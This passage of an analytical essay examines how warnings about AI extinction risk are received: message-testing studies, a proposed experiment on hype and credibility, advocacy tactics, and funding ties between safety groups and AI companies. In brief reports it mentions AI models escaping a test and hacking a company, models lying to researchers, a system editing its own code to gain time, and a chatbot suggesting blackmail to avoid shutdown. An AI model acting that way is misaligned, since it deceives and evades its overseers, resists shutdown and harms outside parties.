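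Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better writing might have helped the extinction messages too, but they did poorly across so many groups that the theme itself seems to have hurt them.

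Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and they think extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly. They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of the danger. They didn't test these explanations or ask whether participants thought the message was company hype. Participants could have marked it as least compelling because they found it implausible or because they found it too depressing to think about.

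Weapons of mass destruction, another of the six themes, did modestly well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This suggests that the conservatives in Engagious' test didn't necessarily reject the idea of a catastrophe. They may respond better to a familiar security threat than to three executives' opinions about the future. The test took place in October 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so no message could mention it.

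### Fear, hope and credibility

An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation bears more directly on how sounding exaggerated weakens a warning. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on AI risk. All three said that advanced AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

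The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk of existential catastrophe the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which seems to have reduced its effect without cancelling it.

The results for policy were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article did slightly better than the other two, though the differences were too small to be sure of. This was apparently because its readers found it more believable and were more confident that regulation would work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. A campaigner who wants a regulator may therefore have less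 reason to frighten people than one who wants a pause.

The experiment used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences. It also didn't randomly vary credibility, so people may have called the article unbelievable partly because they already doubted the danger. The student who ran the study warned that it had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

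### What one reading or one talk can do

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" condition to check that reading could change people's opinions at all. Ninety-seven Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One article said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society much less positively. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, though the evidence for that change was weaker, with a ratio of about 37 to one.

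The result was inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about humans losing control of AI. This is surprising, because many warnings of extinction are about loss of control. The readers may have accepted that AI is dangerous without accepting that humans might lose control of it. But the survey used different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. If the later questions were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a change. The questions about safety testing also differed, so some of the measured loss of confidence in testing could come from that difference.

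Noah Wilson reports a larger shift from a shorter text. In his pilot study, 52% of people who read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. But people are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed, and after reading about a danger, they may feel it is polite to say they are more concerned.

Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put common objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

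The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from seven wide ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, though two people are too few to show a trend. Experts may also have heard Soares's arguments before and made up their minds about them long ago.

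The audience was unusually worried about AI. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those surveyed agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, although their question also asked them to assume that nobody would do much to restrain the companies. People who thought the subject was hype had little reason to attend. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't persuaded.

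Soares's talk is also an imperfect test of how much the speaker matters. His warning can't be an advertisement for the companies' products, but he had a book to sell and he co-wrote the study of his own talk. The survey shows that an outsider can make a receptive audience somewhat more worried, but not whether an executive with the same arguments would have been less persuasive.

### The missing experiment

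No published experiment seems to have made some people more aware of AI hype and then tested how they respond to a warning, but three studies come close.

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read short news texts about advances in either AI or other science. People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest for medicine and largest for dating, where the AI text was about romantic chatbots. So people seem to discount good news about AI, but the texts didn't exaggerate and no warning followed them.

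Hou and colleagues mainly tested the effect of describing AI as if it were human. Critics think such language inflates claims about AI and feeds hype. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Among 718 people, the wording made little or no difference to opinions about jobs, safety or AI's effect on society. But readers can miss the hype in such wording, so this comparison did not test how people react when they decide that a company has misled them.

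Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and randomly gave each one of four readings. The readings included work by Stuart Russell, an academic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. These writers made different arguments, so a difference in the experts' reactions couldn't be attributed to who wrote the reading.

A suitable experiment would use a publicized overclaim that failed, such as Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. Half of the participants would read about the forecast and its failure, and the other half would read an article of the same length about Anthropic that mentioned no forecast. Researchers would then randomly divide each half into three groups. One group would get no warning. The other two would get the same warning, word for word, one from a researcher at an AI company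 and the other from an independent scientist.

Researchers could base the warning on real estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton have given similar odds of AI causing human extinction. Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20%, close to Hubinger's figure for the next decade. Both could therefore honestly say, "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." Researchers would do better to identify them only by their jobs, because Hinton's fame and Nobel Prize would otherwise make him more persuasive for reasons unrelated to his independence.

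Researchers need the groups that get no warning because reading about a failed forecast might by itself change people's fear of AI, which could be mistaken for a change in how they receive warnings. In each half of the sample, the effect of a warning is the average fear of those who got it minus the average fear of those who didn't. The difference between the two halves shows how much reading about the failed forecast changed the warning's effect.

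The main theories predict different results. The figures in the table are invented examples of how many percentage points a warning would add to people's estimate of the danger.

| What distrust of hype does | Company, no overclaim | Company, after overclaim | Scientist, no overclaim | Scientist, after overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It discredits every warning about AI | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| It discredits only the company's warnings | 6 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
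| It makes the company seem more dangerous | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| It has no effect on warnings | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The first row would be the most worrying for independent scientists, because they would be distrusted because of exaggerations they never made. In the second row, they could protect themselves by making clear that they don't work for a company.

Researchers should ask people separately how likely it is that somebody will build extremely powerful AI and how likely such AI would be to cause a catastrophe. A failed forecast might lower people's first estimate and raise their second, and answers to a single question about danger might not show either change.

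Suppose a company's warning normally raises fear by a quarter of a standard deviation and the overclaim halves that effect. The experiment would then need about 12,000 people, 2,000 in each of its six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined. Asking everyone about their fear at the start as well would cut the total to about 6,000 if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7.

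Two more groups could help separate the effect of exaggeration from that of salesmanship. Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would replace radiologists, and he had no radiology software to sell. If reading about that prediction damaged his warning as much as Amodei's forecast damaged the company's warning, people would seem to be punishing error more than self-interest.

Participants would already have heard years of claims about AI, so one more failed forecast might not change many minds. If the experiment found no difference, earlier hype might still have reduced trust in warnings. Researchers could partly test this by showing another group a company forecast that came true. If that group then took the company's warning more seriously than the other participants did, past hype had probably been making people discount such warnings.

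## How safety advocates have tried to separate their case from company marketing

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) for people who distrust him. Its director, Evan Greer, wrote that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but she urged people to believe the executives when they call their technology dangerous.

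Taken literally, this means she needs a reason to fear AI other than the executives' word. She told lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities that AI affects most. Safety advocates have spent several years looking for a case that could persuade people who distrust the companies in this way.

### Arguing from how AI is made

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument that depends least on the companies. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing goals into its code, and nobody can reliably read its aims from those numbers. A model may therefore be helpful in training for reasons that won't keep it helpful later, when it is more capable or faces a new situation.

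Soares discussed a comparison between AI training and human evolution on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Selecting for one thing can therefore produce a creature that wants something else. The comparison is imperfect because developers can deliberately test and retrain a model, which evolution could not do. Readers can assess this reasoning using a machine learning textbook, without relying on company press releases, but the argument doesn't predict when the danger might arrive.

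Soares thinks the blunt version of the argument persuades people. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes seeking advance endorsements for the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and the endorsements don't show which part of the book impressed people.

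In the same essay, Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, the most cited researchers and "the lab heads" don't. Someone who suspects the warnings are marketing could easily reply that the lab heads benefit from that marketing.

### Speakers with no AI to sell

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, pays popular online creators to explain the danger. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

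ControlAI (2026) counts 14 such videos, made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. It also reports that about 30,000 people used its online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. The number of messages later passed 195,000.

The messages seem to have won over few of the British lawmakers who support ControlAI. By May 2026, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed its statement, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) attributes only about five to ten of those signatures to emails from the public. Most of the rest came from meetings with a team of about three people. Nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment's authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The creators have clearly helped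 ControlAI reach the public, but there is much less evidence that they have helped it change policy.

Green is a believable messenger partly because he doesn't fully agree with his sponsor. He told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took several views seriously. Other creators have closer ties to the movement. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. These creators aren't selling AI, but some have been paid to talk about its dangers, and a suspicious viewer would want to know that.

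The industry's allies do the same thing, apparently with less disclosure. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor.

Academics can also make the case instead of executives. ControlAI says its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where the witnesses included David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Tegmark is also a campaigner who leads the Future of Life Institute.

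### Incidents in place of predictions

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, now runs a campaign led by online creators. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined and calls for a global slowdown. One creator, who makes videos as Joseph's Machines, said he signed because AI models had escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked a real company. He said hundreds of models were involved, while OpenAI said several, but he may have been counting copies.

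People can accept his reason without trusting a chief executive's forecast. Engagious had some success with the same substitution. Its conservative groups responded better to the break-in than to three executives' opinions.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about incidents. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes its name from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, before the technology justifies it, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. By the time the technology has improved, people have learned to regard that worry as foolish. This differs slightly from crying wolf, because the person who spoils a later warning may have no connection to the person who gives it.

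Yudkowsky and Soares cite small incidents from tests, in which OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude lied to researchers and a system called the AI Scientist tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. They complain that people used to say such events would count as warning signs, but did nothing when they happened. The response to the Hugging Face break-in was much stronger, which suggests that a real victim makes an incident harder to dismiss.

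Advocates can also exaggerate incidents. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until Spartz found another detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views, the Inquirer reports. The title had some basis in the paper, but viewers who later learn that this was a company's test scenario may feel misled. The episode also shows how criti-hype spreads, since an advocate gave a company's research a more frightening headline and a far larger audience.

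### Treating the companies as opponents

Warnings from people who campaign to stop an industry's main project are unlikely to be marketing for it. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing such systems, and Team Human wants governments to track AI chips and enforce a "speed limit".

Calling for a slowdown set advocates apart from the companies until September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies called for one too. McKay (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that none of the three steps in Amodei's plan would slow development much on its own. Advocates who want to sound different from him now have to ask for something he hasn't offered, such as a ban or a limit that companies can't lift by themselves.

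The best evidence that naming an opponent helps comes from *UK Compass*, a British study in which participants rated how persuasive five policy messages were from moment to moment. The highest-scoring messages all named somebody responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that blamed nobody did well at first, then lost their appeal once people reflected on them. In a warning about AI, a company racing to build superintelligence easily fits as the responsible party, and a binding rule fits as the remedy.

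ControlAI has collected 125 signatures from politicians in its campaign in Parliament. The statement they signed describes superintelligence as a threat to security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't call for a ban, which is ControlAI's main goal, so the signatures don't show how many of the politicians support one.

lgonza's assessment ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, and counts eight others for comparison. But one of those, the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, since its other signatories sat in the House of Lords or in devolved legislatures. It also started with a much less familiar issue and no contacts. In March 2026, 11 members of Parliament backed an amendment that would let ministers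 order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, which is a stronger sign of commitment than a signature.

Soares thinks weak demands do harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. Soares asks why its supporters wanted paperwork if they believed that everyone might die. He thinks politicians noticed the mismatch and concluded that the bill was really about helping established companies against new ones. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded instead that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

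Even a strong demand can favour the largest companies, so Greer wants rules that don't entrench them or undermine open-source models.

### Starting with harms people already see

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports the trial's scores on an index that runs to 100.

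| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions. Extinction ranked last, as it did when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on Americans. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero during three years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 with news of teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

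The essay recommends starting with harms like these and using them to build support for broader rules. Its main precedent is the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and public attention moved from bad content to how companies design their products. Britain's Online Safety Act eventually covered far more than the harm that prompted it, and it has survived repeated attacks because child safety has support in every party.

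A similar coalition has begun to form around AI. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include ControlAI and Pause AI, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. The last three can want limits on AI companies without believing in superintelligence.

These allies may not support the later part of the argument. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. The essay contrasts Pause AI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people, with more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support.

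The essay also cites a survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation that ran the survey, describe that concern as steady at about 60%. The figures probably come from different questions, and they are poor evidence that warnings of extinction have backfired.

ControlAI talks almost entirely about extinction when it briefs politicians, so warnings about extinction have not failed with every audience. A politician who gives an adviser half an hour can follow a longer argument than someone scrolling past a video.

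### Andrew Ng's objection

The computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed respect in a 2023 letter for people who sincerely fear extinction from AI. He still respects them, but he objects to groups that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng describes a large British study, apparently the Social Change Lab's, and concludes that campaigners will now switch from extinction to the environment, warfare, jobs and children because those subjects test better.

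Ng calls each of these a serious subject, but he complains that people who choose a subject for its effect will present it one-sidedly, and that bad laws will follow. He thinks the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage from data centres. He also says that oil companies once spread fear of nuclear power, and that this led to more air pollution and millions of early deaths. His test is whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever will sway the public. Ng has a stake in the matter, since he teaches AI online and invests in AI companies, but anyone can apply his test.

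Some advocates' own words support Ng. The essay's author writes that "you don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", which is close to what he suspects. The Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* asked donors for $52,750, with a budget that included a workshop for practitioners and a briefing for policymakers.

The Social Change Lab promised to publish all its results, so opponents can read them, as Ng did. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to build demand for regulation by talking about jobs and children, because politicians seldom act on an issue that voters rank low. The essay's author says that present harms are real, that he isn't asking anyone to stop working on extinction risk, and that experts should write the laws so that public anger doesn't produce bad ones.

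These replies are good enough for a campaigner who believes what she says about jobs and asks for a law that would protect them, but not for one who privately considers data centres' water use trivial and campaigns on it anyway. If her audience found out, they would have the same reason to distrust her as to distrust a company. Soares, who disagrees with Ng about the danger, partly shares this concern and thinks advocates who substitute a milder worry for their real one look "fishy".

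### How certain to sound

Advocates also disagree about whether to state their doubts. In one online exchange, a writer argued that admitting uncertainty makes it harder for opponents to use a false alarm against the whole movement. Another advocate replied that politicians rarely act urgently on hedged language, and that only technical experts would think less of a speaker for being too confident. He considered policymakers and the public a more important audience now than those experts.

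The studies of false alarms favour the first writer on credibility, but they don't settle whether hedging delays action. Soares's experience with endorsements favours plain speaking, but he compares people who mention extinction with people who avoid mentioning it. He says he means courage about what to say, and accepts that an overconfident manner can annoy people. One critic of his advice added that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't find it obvious.

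Much of this dispute disappears if speakers give odds, since a one in ten chance of extinction leaves a lot of room for doubt but is still alarming. ControlAI gives donors odds on its own plan. The title of its *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence) implies that the plan will probably fail. ControlAI also promises to speak to lawmakers "without mincing words", which doesn't rule out giving them odds too.

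### Evidence and testimony from inside the companies

Despite these efforts, advocates still often quote the companies. In August 2026, ControlAI's Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti based a warning on OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) added a press report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging such dangers. At the Frame Fellowship's event in Berkeley, speakers advised creators to look for video ideas in research papers, including those from companies they want governments to regulate. One of the speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, used to work at Anthropic.

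Advocates rely on the companies' people as well as their tests. ControlAI's statement for British politicians begins by citing "CEOs of leading AI companies". Team Human points out that the heads of all four leading companies want a slowdown and that more than 1,300 of their employees have asked for help with one. (The employees' letter now has 1,386 signers.)

The response to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows why campaigners do this. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty, Lichtenberg reports. No academic's warning had produced such a quick response from both American parties.

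Advocates can reasonably use a company's words against it when those words are unflattering. Team Human says that AI companies don't fully understand what they are building "by their own admission", and the news about OpenAI's dismantled team made that company look careless. This justification is weaker for citing the claim that a model has critical hacking abilities, and it doesn't justify citing executives' general opinions about extinction. ControlAI could remove the chief executives from its statement and still cite Nobel laureates and scientists.

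### Shared money, staff and friends

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the biggest donors to AI safety work. Both also invested early in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have used this link to accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

The personal ties are just as close. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Moskovitz's main charity, now called Coefficient Giving. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Her brother Dario once shared a house with Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, at a time when Dario Amodei and Christiano were advising the charity, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on an effective altruism forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries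 to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI safety.)

Anthropic's success could make the safety movement more dependent on it. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued at up to $37.8 billion before the company went public. The pledge names no recipients and isn't legally binding, but safety groups are obvious candidates. The Next Web observes that the money comes from the same few companies, whether it is donated by founders, employees or the companies themselves. Independent evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR has dealt with its dependence on developers' money, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models.

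Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, to oppose a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* asks AI safety political groups to disclose their donors. Disclosure would let voters judge the groups' ties to their donors, though it wouldn't make the groups independent.

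Advocates differ in how they separate their case from company marketing. One early investor in Anthropic has written that he worried about seeming to endorse the company, but that its founders would have raised the money without him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he conceded much of the critics' point, warning that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly.

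Kokotajlo's test is good because it is based on what a group asks for. ControlAI wants to prohibit the product that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build, which is hard to explain as marketing for either company. A group deserves more suspicion if it takes money from people with Anthropic shares and asks only for reports that Anthropic already publishes.

### Alarm as a livelihood

Advocates can also profit from fear without helping any AI company. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made this charge in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in April 2023. She wrote that Altman at least used apocalyptic marketing to sell actual products. She thought worse of people who sell panic itself for a living, and named Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. She called this "Panic-as-a-Business" and predicted that they would never admit to being wrong if no catastrophe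 came.

Weiss-Blatt also examined the Future of Life Institute's funding. The institute began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, and his foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million in funding in 2021. Musk has since become the head of an AI company.

Weiss-Blatt is right that professional advocates are interested sources. Their salaries, book sales and speaking invitations depend partly on the public's fear, and an organisation that exists to prevent extinction would find it hard to announce that the risk had turned out to be small. Spartz's title about murder shows how competition for viewers can reward exaggeration. Weiss-Blatt's essay is less convincing when it treats income as a sign of bad faith, since cancer charities also depend on people's fear of cancer. Critics of alarm can also make a living from it, and Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, where Ng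 says he learned about the British study.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, has responded to the suspicion that Musk controls OpenAI's critics. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports him saying that much of the movement is very critical of safety at Musk's company, xAI. This is fair evidence that Musk doesn't control the whole movement, though it doesn't show how freely any particular group would criticise its largest donor.

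Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before there was much money in doing so, but people can come to depend on a cause they took up for other reasons. It is therefore worth asking each advocate Weiss-Blatt's question about what would make them admit a mistake. Those who have published a probability and a date have at least begun to answer it.
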